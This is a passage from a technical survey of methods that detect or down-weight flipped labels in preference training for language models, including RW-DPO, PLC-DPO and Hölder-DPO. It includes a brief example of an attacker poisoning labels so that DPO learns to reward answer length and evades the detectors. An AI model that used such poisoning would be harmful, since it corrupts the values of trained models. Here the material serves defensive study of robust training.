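R3M can reduce the influence of a wrong label but can't learn from it. A label known to be flipped is still informative, because its opposite is correct. To use this information in training, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its label is correct rather than flipped.

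Write $m_i=\tanh(g_i/2)$ for the agreement between the model and the label. It runs from −1, when the model is certain that the label is wrong, to 1, when it is certain that the label is right. The true preference matches the label with probability $(1+m_i)/2$, so the probability of the observed label is

$$w_i\,\frac{1+m_i}{2}+(1-w_i)\,\frac{1-m_i}{2}=\frac12+\Big(w_i-\frac12\Big)m_i$$

For a pair with a margin of −2, the agreement is −0.76, and the weight has these effects:

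| Weight | Probability of the observed label | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | same as ordinary DPO |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | same direction, weaker pull |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | none |
| 0 | 0.88 | same as DPO with the label reversed |

The likelihood alone can't determine the weights. Maximizing it would set the weight of every label that contradicts the model's current prediction to 0, so training would reinforce the model's existing predictions. Reversing every label in the dataset and replacing every $w_i$ with $1-w_i$ would also leave the likelihood unchanged. RW-DPO therefore has to assume that most labels are right, which it does by penalizing every weight below 1.

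### A price for distrust

The charge depends on $u_i=-\log w_i$, which is 0 for a fully trusted label and grows as the weight falls. Luo and colleagues use the minimax-concave penalty, a standard tool for keeping most estimates at exactly zero:

$$\varrho(u)=\begin{cases}\lambda u-\dfrac{u^2}{2a} & \text{if } u\le a\lambda\\[2mm] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } u>a\lambda\end{cases}$$

The penalty for lowering a weight rises steeply at first, so minor disagreement isn't enough to lower it. The penalty then rises more slowly until the weight falls to $w_{\text{sat}}=e^{-a\lambda}$, after which it stays constant. A full reversal therefore has a finite penalty of $a\lambda^2/2$. With an $L_1$ penalty on the same scale, it would be infinite, because $-\log 0$ is infinite.

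In practice, the analyst chooses $w_{\text{sat}}$ and a cut-off $c$, with $\lambda=e^c-1$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train with ordinary DPO, and set every weight to 1.
2. Divide each margin by a robust measure of spread, $\hat s=1.4826\times\text{MAD}$ of all the margins, to get $z_i=g_i/\hat s$. Calculate the agreement $m_i=\tanh(z_i/2)$ from this standardised margin.
3. Find the current price of lowering each weight further, $\varpi_i=\max\{\lambda+\tfrac1a\log w_i,\;0\}$.
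4. Set $w_i=1$ if $m_i\ge0$. Otherwise set $$w_i=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\varpi_i\,(1-m_i)}{2|m_i|\,(1+\varpi_i)}\right\}$$
5. Update the language model with weighted DPO steps, using the original margins, and return to step 2.

On the first pass, a weight falls below 1 exactly when $z_i$ is below $-c$. A lower weight then faces a lower price, so it can keep falling on later passes. With $c=1$ and $w_{\text{sat}}=0.3$, and with the margins held fixed, the formula gives these weights:

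| Standardised margin | Weight after one update | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| −2.5 | 0.69 | 0, on the ninth update |

The boundary between reduced and reversed labels is at −1.87 for these settings. If the original margin is also −1.5, a weight of 0.71 lowers the pair's pull from 0.82 to 0.17, which is a larger correction than the weight may suggest.

Without standardisation, a fixed cut-off would flag more and more pairs, because margins grow as a model trains and reducing the weight of contradicted labels makes them grow faster. Luo and colleagues don't subtract the median, so a negative $z_i$ still means that the model contradicts the label. In the earlier example with ten margins, each of the two flips would have a $z_i$ of −6.7 instead of the −13.3 obtained by subtracting the median.

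### What one label can reveal

Even a perfect model would misjudge some labels. Suppose the true margin between two answers has size $|d|$, and a label is equally likely to be clean or flipped. A clean label favours the better answer with probability $\sigma(|d|)$, and a flipped label favours the worse one with the same probability. The best possible rule is therefore to call a label flipped if it favours the worse answer. This rule is wrong whenever an honest annotator originally chose the worse answer, whether or not someone then flipped the label. Its error rate is

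$$1-\sigma(|d|)=\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

or 27% at a margin of 1 and 4.7% at a margin of 3. No method can do better with one label per comparison, because the label is a single yes-or-no answer and the rule already uses the true margin.

In real data, flips are usually less common than clean labels, so a contradicted label is less likely to be a flip than if the two were equally common. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the odds that a contradicted label is a flip are $e^{|d|}\,\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The table shows the corresponding probabilities.

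| True margin | Error at equal odds | Contradicted labels that are flips, 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 28% | 45% | 65% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 51% | 69% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

With 5% flips, only about 51% of contradicted labels are flips even at a margin of 3. At smaller margins, most contradicted labels are unflipped, so reversing all of them would add more errors than it removed.

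Actual margins may often be smaller than 3. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which implies a margin of about 1.6 if every comparison had the same margin. At that margin, the best rule errs on 16% of labels at equal odds.

Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder. For large margins, the error rate is roughly $e^{-|d|}$, so we expect about $n\,e^{-|d|}$ mistakes among $n$ comparisons. Luo and colleagues prove that perfect recovery is possible if every margin is somewhat larger than $\log n$, and impossible if a fixed share of the margins stays bounded as the dataset grows. For 20,000 comparisons, $\log n$ is 9.9. At that margin, an honest annotator would choose the worse answer about once in 20,000 comparisons.

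### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Luo and colleagues compare RW-DPO with *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), a method from two months earlier that classifies each pair as clean, flipped, or a tie in which neither answer is clearly better. PLC-DPO computes a score $z_i$ by subtracting a running mean from the pair's margin and dividing the result by a running standard deviation. A high $z_i$ counts as evidence for a clean label, a low one for a flipped label, and one near zero for a tie.

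PLC-DPO turns this evidence into three weights that add up to 1, and trains on a weighted mixture of the ordinary loss, the loss for the reversed label, and a loss that shrinks the margin. Once the correction begins, the reversed label of every pair therefore gets at least a little weight.

Because PLC-DPO subtracts the mean margin, it can count a pair as evidence of a flip even when the model agrees with the label. For example, if the average margin is 2, a pair with a margin of 1 has a negative $z_i$. In one test, Cho and colleagues deliberately reversed 5% of the labels, and "flipped" was the most likely state for 26% of all pairs.

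### Clear-cut flips in simulated data

Luo and colleagues tested how well the methods find flipped labels in simulated data with 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and 10 or 50 features. In the most favourable design, they flipped 5 or 10% of the labels, choosing only from comparisons with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction. This imitates careless clicks on easy questions. The $L_1$ mean shift in the table applies R3M's kind of correction to logistic regression.

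| Method | Detection rate | Swamping rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.91 |
| Trimmed logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.004 | 0.95 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.99 | 0.151 | 0.35 |
| $L_1$ mean shift | 0.99 | 0.345 | 0.19 |

The $L_1$ mean shift found almost every flip but also flagged about a third of the clean labels. One likely reason is that a small penalty allows shifts even for pairs whose labels match the model's ranking. PLC-DPO had the same problem to a lesser degree. It doesn't flag pairs explicitly, so Luo and colleagues counted a pair as flagged if "flipped" was its most likely state.

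Trimmed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, detected wrong labels about as well as RW-DPO. Its weakness, which Čížek identified, is that it is biased when the labels are clean. In a separate design without flips, the error in its coefficients was 72% of their true size, compared with 18% for RW-DPO and 16% for an ordinary fit.

The size of the true margins mattered more than the choice between these two methods. When Luo and colleagues allowed flips on any comparison with a margin of at least 1.5, RW-DPO's detection rate was 0.70 and its precision was 0.83. With a minimum margin of 4.5, they rose to 0.98 and 0.94. Settings that allowed full reversal corrected only 27% of the flips in the hardest case and 85% in the easiest, but at least 98% of the labels they reversed were wrong.

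All of these simulations gave the methods two advantages that they would rarely have in practice. The true reward was a weighted sum of the features that the model used, so the model could represent it exactly. Every method's settings were also chosen on a validation set with clean labels.

### Detection in a language model

The results were much weaker when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and flipped 10, 20 or 30% of the labels at random. A full initial DPO fit would have taken a lot of compute, so they used ordinary DPO for only the first 7% of the training updates. After that, they recalculated the weights for each batch as it came up, over two passes through the data.

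| Labels flipped | Detection rate | Swamping rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

RW-DPO found only 30 to 31% of the flips and wrongly flagged 11 to 13% of the clean pairs. At 20% flips, it flagged about 1,220 of the 3,970 flipped pairs and about 1,810 clean ones. Deleting all the flagged pairs would lower the contamination rate only from 20% to about 16%. Reversing their labels instead would raise it to 23%.

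The settings in this experiment sensibly prevented reversal. The lowest possible weight was 0.54, so RW-DPO could almost cancel a suspect label but not reverse it. The swamping rate may be somewhat overstated, because the original UltraFeedback labels already contained errors. Cho and colleagues found that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the original labels in a held-out sample.

Despite this weak detection, the trained models were good. Luo and colleagues used a reward model to compare the models' answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality.

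| Labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO's correction that fell on flips | PLC-DPO's correction that fell on flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 26% | 10% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 43% | 20% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% | 51% | 30% |

The last two columns show how much of each method's total correction went to flipped pairs. For PLC-DPO, the share equals the flip rate, as it would if the method chose pairs at random. RW-DPO corrected flipped pairs about two to three times as strongly as clean ones. Their average win rates were still almost identical, at 54.1% for RW-DPO and 54.0% for PLC-DPO, so a good trained model doesn't prove that the method found the bad labels.

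Correcting the added flips can't explain all of the improvement, because with no added flips, RW-DPO still had a win rate of 52.8% and PLC-DPO had 53.8%. Both methods were also worse than ordinary DPO at predicting the clean test labels. With 30% flips, their accuracy was about 61%, compared with 65% for DPO, even though their answers were far better according to the judge. Both methods may mainly stop the model from fitting its training labels too closely, which would help whether or not those labels are wrong.

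The comparison may be a little unfair to PLC-DPO. Luo and colleagues took RW-DPO's weights from the second pass, when the model had seen each label once. They recalculated PLC-DPO's weights from the finished model, which had seen each label twice and so had more chance to fit the flipped labels.

Cho and colleagues report mixed results for PLC-DPO's flip score. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the score had an AUC of 0.731, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But in a test they call hard-pair corruption, the AUC was only 0.293 when 5% of labels were reversed. Flipped labels tended to look less suspicious than untouched ones, as happens with masking. The AUC rose to 0.493 with 20% of labels reversed and 0.592 with 30%. Cho and colleagues say that the scores guide training and shouldn't be used to audit the labels.

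### Starting in the right direction

RW-DPO estimates each label's reliability using a model first trained on those same labels, so its success depends on the initial fit. Luo and colleagues prove that it can recover the true direction of preference, and identify the flipped labels with large enough margins, even if a fixed share of the labels is wrong. This goes beyond R3M's guarantee, but it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features, that every label is either fully reliable or reversed, and that typical margins grow faster than $\log n$. Most importantly, the initial DPO fit must point in nearly the right direction. Its scale doesn't matter, because RW-DPO standardises the margins.

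Random flips usually satisfy the last condition because they shrink the fitted coefficient vector without changing its direction, at least when the features are symmetrically distributed. Luo and colleagues expect ordinary DPO to meet the condition in this case, but they don't prove it. Their language-model settings also fall outside the theory.

Feature-dependent flips can make DPO learn the wrong reward, even when they affect only a minority of labels. Suppose the better answer is always the more accurate one, and all preferences are clear. An attacker flips a label whenever a scorer that also rewards length would score the less accurate answer higher, which happens on 20% of pairs. Every label now agrees with that scorer, so DPO learns to reward length, no pair has a negative margin, and RW-DPO leaves every weight at 1. The 80% of labels that are correct don't help, because they also agree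 with the scorer that rewards length.

Less extreme cases also cause problems. In another simulation by Luo and colleagues, the features had skewed distributions, and flips were more common for certain values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, the estimate was 34 degrees from the true direction with ordinary DPO and only slightly closer, at 32 degrees, with RW-DPO. A fit to the correct labels was 9 degrees off. At a 40% flip rate, DPO and RW-DPO were both almost 60 degrees off.

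Methods that correct every comparison alike can do worse than no correction. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF based on answer length to create a bias towards shorter answers. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr. DPO, which guards against noise in general without modelling individual pairs, did worse than ordinary DPO.

*When Human Preferences Flip* uses features of each pair to estimate the probability that its label was flipped, whereas R3M assumes that wrong labels are rare. This could detect a bias towards short answers if length is among the features. Luo and colleagues point out that the estimate is reliable only if the model of how flips arise is correct, so the analyst has to know roughly what kind of error to look for.

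## A loss that ignores extreme labels: Hölder-DPO

R3M and RW-DPO estimate an extra number for every comparison. Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the loss instead, so that a label has less influence on training the more strongly the model's prediction contradicts it. The same redescending behaviour exposed all ten outliers in the Hawkins–Bradu–Kass data. The trained model also provides an estimate of the contamination rate and a list of suspect labels.

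### Why a contradicted label keeps its pull

Ordinary DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-g)$, which approaches 1 as the margin $g$ falls. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this weighting risky, because a very negative margin may mean that the label is wrong rather than that the model has more to learn.

Fujisawa and colleagues use influence functions to find that a small share of flipped labels shifts the fitted parameters roughly in proportion to the average pull of those labels. They conclude that no earlier version of DPO is redescending.

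Conservative DPO mixes the loss for the label with a little of the loss for its reverse. Writing $\ell(g)=-\log\sigma(g)$ and $c$ for the analyst's guess at the flip rate, it minimises $(1-c)\,\ell(g)+c\,\ell(-g)$. The pull of an extreme label is then $1-c$. (Fujisawa and colleagues print a minus sign between the two terms, but the limit is the same.)

Robust DPO does have the minus sign, and a divisor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

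$$\frac{(1-c)\,\ell(g)-c\,\ell(-g)}{1-2c}$$

With $c=0.2$, an extreme label has a pull of 1.33, more than under ordinary DPO. The correction still works if the flips are random and $c$ matches the true flip rate, because the expected loss then equals the loss on clean labels. In the dataset where every pair has a true margin of 3, robust DPO recovers that margin despite 20% flips, while ordinary DPO gives 1.22. So a loss can undo masking without being redescending, but only if the analyst knows the flip rate.

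The case against distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO) is weaker. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed it to reduce the influence of unreliable pairs without estimating a flip rate. Its loss is

$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i \sigma(g_i)^{1/\beta'}\Big)$$

and its pull on pair $i$ is $\sigma(-g_i)$ multiplied by $\sigma(g_i)^{1/\beta'}$ and divided by the average of that power over the dataset. Fujisawa and colleagues find that the pull stays constant for extreme flips, but their formula takes the average over the flipped pairs alone. The numerator and the denominator then shrink together. In training, the average covers the whole dataset and stays well above zero, so the pull of an extreme flip does fade to zero. Dr. DPO therefore seems to be redescending after all.

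ROPO's own loss lies in between. A setting $\alpha$ controls how far the pull falls. With $\alpha=6$, the pull peaks at 1 near a margin of −0.3, then declines toward 0.49 as the margin becomes more negative.

### The Hölder-DPO loss

Ordinary DPO minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels and the model's predictions. This measure of mismatch grows without limit as the model gives a label a probability closer to zero. Hölder-DPO uses the density power divergence, a standard robust alternative. If $p_i=\sigma(g_i)$ is the fitted probability of label $i$, training minimises

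$$\frac1N\sum_i\Big[-(1+\gamma)\,p_i^{\gamma}+\gamma\,p_i^{1+\gamma}\Big], \qquad \gamma>0$$

Each term runs from −1 when $p_i=1$ to 0 when $p_i=0$, so a single bad label can change the sum by at most 1. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the influence of a flipped label is its pull under DPO multiplied by $p_i^{\gamma}$. With a margin of −5 and their default of $\gamma=2$, that factor is about 0.00004.

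The loss they actually train with differs slightly from the one in their theorem. Differentiating it gives a pull of

$$\gamma(1+\gamma)\,p_i^{\gamma}(1-p_i)^2$$

which has an extra factor of $1-p_i$. The exact divergence sums over both labels that a pair could have received, but the training loss uses only the observed one. Fujisawa and colleagues call this approximation coarse and list it as a limitation. The table compares the pulls, with $c=0.2$ and $\gamma=2$.

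| Margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.07 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.0003 |

With $\gamma=2$, a pair with a margin of −2 influences training as much as a pair at +2, and near-ties influence it most. This is because the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse add up to −1. If every label has the same chance $\rho$ of being flipped, the expected loss is therefore $(1-2\rho)$ times the clean loss, minus $\rho$. Flipping 40% of labels at random cuts the training signal to a fifth of its strength, but in a large dataset random flips don't change which model has the lowest loss. Dr. DPO has the same property at $\beta'=1$.

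This is enough to remove the masking in the margin-of-3 dataset. With 20% flips, 77.2% of the labels favour the better answer. Labels on both sides have equal influence on the fitted margin, so the majority determines its direction and it keeps growing. Every label that the fit contradicts ends up with a probability near zero. As with R3M at $\lambda=0.5$, these include nearly all the flips and a few clean labels.

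The redescending property alone would not have achieved this, because it removes the influence of labels that are already extreme, and masked flips are not extreme. With $\gamma=1$, the loss is $(1-p)^2-1$, the Brier score (a standard squared-error measure for forecasts) minus a constant. It is lowest when the fitted probability equals the observed share, 77.2%, so the margin is 1.22 and the flips are as well hidden as under DPO. The exact density power divergence would also give a margin of 1.22 for any $\gamma$.

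With $\gamma=2$, the approximation also pushes the model's probabilities towards 0 and 1, even where honest annotators often disagree, so the probabilities no longer indicate how often people would choose each answer.

### A scale that estimates the contamination rate

If the flipped labels have no influence, the model is left to fit the clean distribution multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the contamination rate. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's probabilities by a scale parameter $\xi$. The best value of $\xi$ should be close to $1-\varepsilon$ and can be computed in closed form, so $\xi$ doesn't need to be trained.

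A direct estimate from the data doesn't work, because it is never below 1. They correct it by multiplying by $\bar p$, the average fitted probability:

$$\hat\xi=\bar p\;\frac{\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_i p_i^{1+\gamma}}, \qquad \hat\varepsilon=1-\hat\xi$$

If every clean label has probability 1 and every flipped label has probability 0, then $\hat\xi$ equals the clean share. Fujisawa and colleagues print the final estimate as $\min\{0,\,1-\hat\xi\}$. This must be a misprint for $\max\{0,\,1-\hat\xi\}$, because they also prove that $\hat\xi$ never exceeds 1, so the minimum would always be zero. The maximum always equals $1-\hat\xi$ for the same reason.

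Detection then takes three steps:

1. Train the language model with the Hölder-DPO loss.
2. Calculate $\hat\varepsilon$ from the fitted probabilities of the training labels.
3. Sort the labels by fitted probability and flag the lowest $N\hat\varepsilon$ of them, rounded down.

The procedure needs no trusted comparisons and no gradient for each label, which makes it much cheaper than influence functions on a large dataset.

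The estimate depends on how confident the model is. Suppose 40% of the labels are flipped, and the model gives every clean label a probability of 0.75 and every flipped one 0.25. The model ranks every clean label above every flipped one, but with $\gamma=2$ the estimated rate is only 23%. If all the probabilities were equal, it would be zero. A badly contaminated dataset can therefore look fairly clean if the wrong labels have pulled the model's probabilities closer together.

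For any fixed set of probabilities, a larger $\gamma$ gives a larger estimate. In the example above, $\gamma=6$ raises it from 23% to 27%.

### Film reviews with random flips

Fujisawa and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews from IMDb. They used the first 20 tokens of each review as a prompt, generated four continuations with the small language model GPT2-large, and formed six pairs from them. They used a sentiment classifier to score which continuation in each pair was more positive, and discarded pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less. This left 10,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They then flipped 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the training labels at random.

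Hölder-DPO produced more positive text than ordinary, conservative, robust and distributionally robust DPO at every flip rate, and its text became only slightly less positive as the flip rate rose. The estimated contamination rate was accurate up to 20% and then levelled off.

The next table shows the results at 40% flips. The detection and swamping rates follow from the published precision and estimated rate.

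| $\gamma$ | Estimated rate | Precision | Detection rate | Swamping rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.643 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.237 | 0.929 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.308 | 0.890 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.412 | 0.833 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.438 | 0.786 | 0.86 | 0.16 |

With $\gamma=2$, the method flagged about 2,370 of the 10,000 labels, and 2,200 of these were real flips. There were 4,000 flips, so it missed 45%. Deleting the flagged labels would lower the contamination rate from 40% to about 24%. With $\gamma=6$, the method caught 86% of the flips. Deleting the labels it flagged would leave about 10% of the remaining labels wrong, but would also remove about 690 clean labels.

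Fujisawa and colleagues point out that the high precision at $\gamma=2$ comes partly from the low estimate. A short list drawn from the bottom of a good ranking contains few mistakes. They recommend $\gamma=2$ because it did well throughout, but finding most of the flips in this dataset would have required a $\gamma$ of 6 or more, and an analyst would not have known that without the true rate.

The jump in precision between $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=2$ fits the calculation above, where $\gamma=1$ reproduces the contaminated shares and $\gamma=2$ does not.

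This was a favourable test. A classifier supplied the labels, so none reflected honest disagreement, and the filter removed the closest pairs. The flips also did not depend on the content of the text.

### Answers that GPT-4 rewrote

The second test used Golden HH, a curated version of HH-RLHF with 42,500 training comparisons. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels at random, then trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters). They report almost perfect estimates of the contamination rate and almost perfect precision for both models.

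However, flipped labels are easier to find in Golden HH than in ordinary preference data. Its curators replaced low-quality answers with answers from GPT-4, so the preferred answer often comes from a much stronger model than the rejected one. A flip then marks the weaker model's answer as preferred, and differences in style may be enough to reveal the flip. The result shows that the method can find random flips when the preferred and rejected answers are easy to tell apart.

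Hölder-DPO again produced the best answers. With Phi-2, it was the only method whose answers beat the dataset's preferred answers more than half the time, as judged by a small GPT-4.1 model. It also did best with larger models on OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, with 40% of the labels flipped. An 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 63.1% with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO, 58.0% with ordinary DPO and 57.4% with robust DPO. These win rates don't show how well Hölder-DPO detects wrong labels, because RW-DPO and PLC-DPO have shown that a model can give good answers without good detection.

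### When flipped labels are not improbable

The estimate of the contamination rate depends on what Fujisawa and colleagues call the tail assumption. Under this assumption, if the model were exactly right, flipped labels would have such low probabilities that the average of $p^\gamma$ over them would be close to zero.

We can check this under Bradley–Terry by assuming that every pair has the same true margin and that a flip swaps whatever label an honest annotator gave. The table shows the average of $p^2$ under the true model, followed by two estimates of the contamination rate that the formula gives for data with no flips. One estimate uses the true probabilities, and the other uses the model that training with $\gamma=2$ leads to, which gives every better answer a probability of 1.

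| True margin | Average $p^2$, clean labels | Average $p^2$, flipped labels | Estimate with no flips, true probabilities | Estimate with no flips, extreme probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 14% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The assumption is reasonable at a margin of 5 but poor at a margin of 1, where flipped labels have about half the average $p^2$ of clean ones. The estimate also includes ordinary disagreement between annotators as contamination. If annotators agreed with one another as often as the InstructGPT contractors did, the estimate would be roughly 13 to 16% even for a dataset with no flipped labels. Some of the estimated contamination in the original HH-RLHF labels, about 25%, may therefore be ordinary disagreement.

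Close pairs are difficult for the ranking as well as the estimate. Liang and colleagues considered ordinary DPO with 30% random flips and pairs on which 60% of people prefer the better answer. In that case, a flipped label is guaranteed to have a higher loss than a clean one only if the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values, which is hard to achieve in the middle of training.

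A fully trained model can have the opposite problem. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) trained translation models with DPO on pairs that had a clear winner, then tested them on tied pairs. The models gave most of the ties probabilities close to 0 or 1. A screen based on fitted probability would mistake many arbitrary labels on such ties for obvious flips.

Something similar may have happened when Fujisawa and colleagues cleaned HH-RLHF. They print two of the comparisons that the method removed. The user asks how to take cocaine in one and where to hide a camera among someone's belongings in the other. None of the four answers refuses. Fujisawa and colleagues consider the labels flipped because the rejected answer is slightly more informative, but an annotator who cared about harm could reasonably prefer the less informative one. Both comparisons look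 like close calls between two bad answers, where the choice depends on the criterion.

Removing the flagged comparisons improved the win rates of all the methods tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. This doesn't prove that the removed labels were wrong. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that hard pairs can destabilise preference training, so deleting them could help even if their labels were right. The same pairs were still useful when the model learned to imitate the preferred answer, so deleting them discards information. Comparing these results with those from deleting an equal number of close pairs would help show how much of the gain came from removing errors.

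### Flips that agree with one another

Redescending losses follow the majority of labels, so they fail where most labels are wrong. Two of the three comparisons between verse and prose described earlier had flipped labels. Ordinary DPO learns a margin of 0.69 in favor of the flipped labels. With $\gamma=2$, that margin grows without limit and the one correct label loses all its influence, so the method would flag the correct label as wrong with high confidence.

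Larger patterns cause the same problem. In the earlier example, where an attacker favours longer answers, the model can fit every label, so all the probabilities become high and the estimated contamination rate falls towards zero. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority opinion in the data as truth and minority opinions as noise. They advise against using it where minority views matter, such as in deliberation or opinion formation.

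The starting point can matter too, because the loss is not convex. DPO measures margins relative to the initial model, so every margin starts at zero and every label gets the same weight, whether or not it is flipped. The first updates therefore follow whichever labels dominate the early batches.

With $\gamma=2$, the fit to a group of identical pairs eventually follows the majority label from any starting margin, although progress is very slow when the margin is strongly negative. With a larger $\gamma$, the fit cannot recover once the margin for the better answer falls below a threshold. If 77.2% of the labels favour the better answer, this threshold is −0.61 for $\gamma=4$ and −0.30 for $\gamma=6$. Other pairs may push the margin below it. The majority labels then lose influence faster than the flipped ones, so the fit settles on the wrong answer and treats the majority as errors. Regression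 methods reduce this risk by starting from a crude robust fit, but Hölder-DPO has no equivalent step. The settings that detected the most flips on IMDb are therefore also the most sensitive to a bad start.

### Different corrections for different labels

Hölder-DPO applies one rule to every label with a low probability, whether it is a careless error, a near-tie or a correct but difficult example. Winsorized DPO, since renamed *CompassDPO* (2026), treats these cases differently. According to *PORT* (2026), the original method restricts the influence of outlying pairs by winsorizing, which means pulling extreme values in to a limit instead of discarding them.

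The renamed version makes two corrections, both based on the DPO margin. First, the method mixes in some of the loss for the reversed label when a label conflicts with the direction the model is learning, but only for a limited number of pairs and only after a warm-up period. Second, it softly limits the contribution of the remaining high-loss pairs, so the model can still learn from hard examples. In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the method was more robust than ordinary DPO and other variants across four language models, especially when the experimenters flipped labels.

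The warm-up lets the majority of labels set the direction of training before any label loses influence, which should help with random flips. But if consistent errors have set that direction, the first correction weakens or reverses correct labels, which can do more damage than ignoring those labels.

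## What label-noise studies found by comparing labels with predictions

Hölder-DPO flags a label when the trained model gives it a low probability. But a large enough network can eventually fit every label in its training data, right or wrong, and then no label has a low probability. Researchers in image classification found that they could avoid this problem by judging each label with a model that has not trained on it, or by judging it early in training.

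### Networks that fit any label

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Several standard networks still learned all or nearly all of the labels, though they did no better than guessing on new images. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Standard methods for limiting overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, did not reliably stop networks from learning random labels.

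They also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, so comparing the training labels with the trained network's predictions would have revealed no disagreements. A network can memorise even a single wrong label that resembles no other, whereas the outliers in the Hawkins–Bradu–Kass data could escape detection only as a group.

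Zhang and colleagues show that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ features. For 20,000 comparisons with 4,096 features each, that is about 44,000 parameters, far fewer than any current reward model has.

### Judging labels early in training

Networks tend to learn the true labels first and memorise the incorrect ones later, according to *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021). *Memorization in image classification* (2026) cites *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) for the related finding that networks often learn simpler structure before they fit noise.

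Under the DPO loss, a label contributes more to the gradient the more strongly the model's scores contradict it. Suppose every comparison has a clearly better answer and 20% of the labels are flipped. At first all labels contribute equally, so the correct ones outweigh the flipped ones four to one. Once the model scores the better answers 2 points higher, the flipped labels supply 65% of the total gradient magnitude. A model that can learn only what the pairs have in common stops where the two contributions balance, at a score difference of ln 4, or 1.39. A model that can also memorise individual pairs continues past that point and fits the flipped labels too.

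The margins are therefore most useful after the model has learned the general pattern but before it has learned the exceptions. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) tries to prolong this period by penalising the network for moving away from its own earlier predictions. Without this penalty, even predictions averaged over time eventually fitted the wrong labels.

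All this assumes that wrong labels are harder to learn than correct ones. That is true of random flips, but a model may learn a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers, just as early as the correct pattern.

### Judging labels with a model that has not seen them

Cross-validation splits the data into parts, often four or five, and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so the model can't memorise the labels it predicts. What it memorises about other examples also seems to carry over poorly to new ones. *Memorization in image classification* found that networks trained on the same random labels agreed on the training examples but differed substantially on new ones.

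Preference training often passes through the data only once or twice, which makes it possible to get out-of-sample predictions with less compute. A pair's margin just before the model first trains on it is such a prediction, although the margins of the first pairs come from a model that has learned almost nothing.

Cross-validation solves memorisation but not masking because, like deleting one case at a time, it leaves most of the other errors of the same kind in the training data. The earlier example had three comparisons of verse and prose, two of them with flipped labels. If each comparison is held out in turn, holding out the correct label leaves only the two flips, so the model gives verse an unlimited bonus and the correct label looks certain to be wrong. Holding out a flip leaves one flip and one correct label, so the held-out flip gets an unremarkable probability of 0.5.

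### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a widely used way to turn out-of-sample predictions into a list of suspect labels. It assumes that the error rate depends only on the true class. For example, annotators may mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs, but every photograph of a leopard carries the same risk. The method has five steps:

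1. Use cross-validation to estimate the probability of every class for every example.
2. Give each class $j$ a threshold $t_j$, the average probability of class $j$ among the examples labelled $j$.
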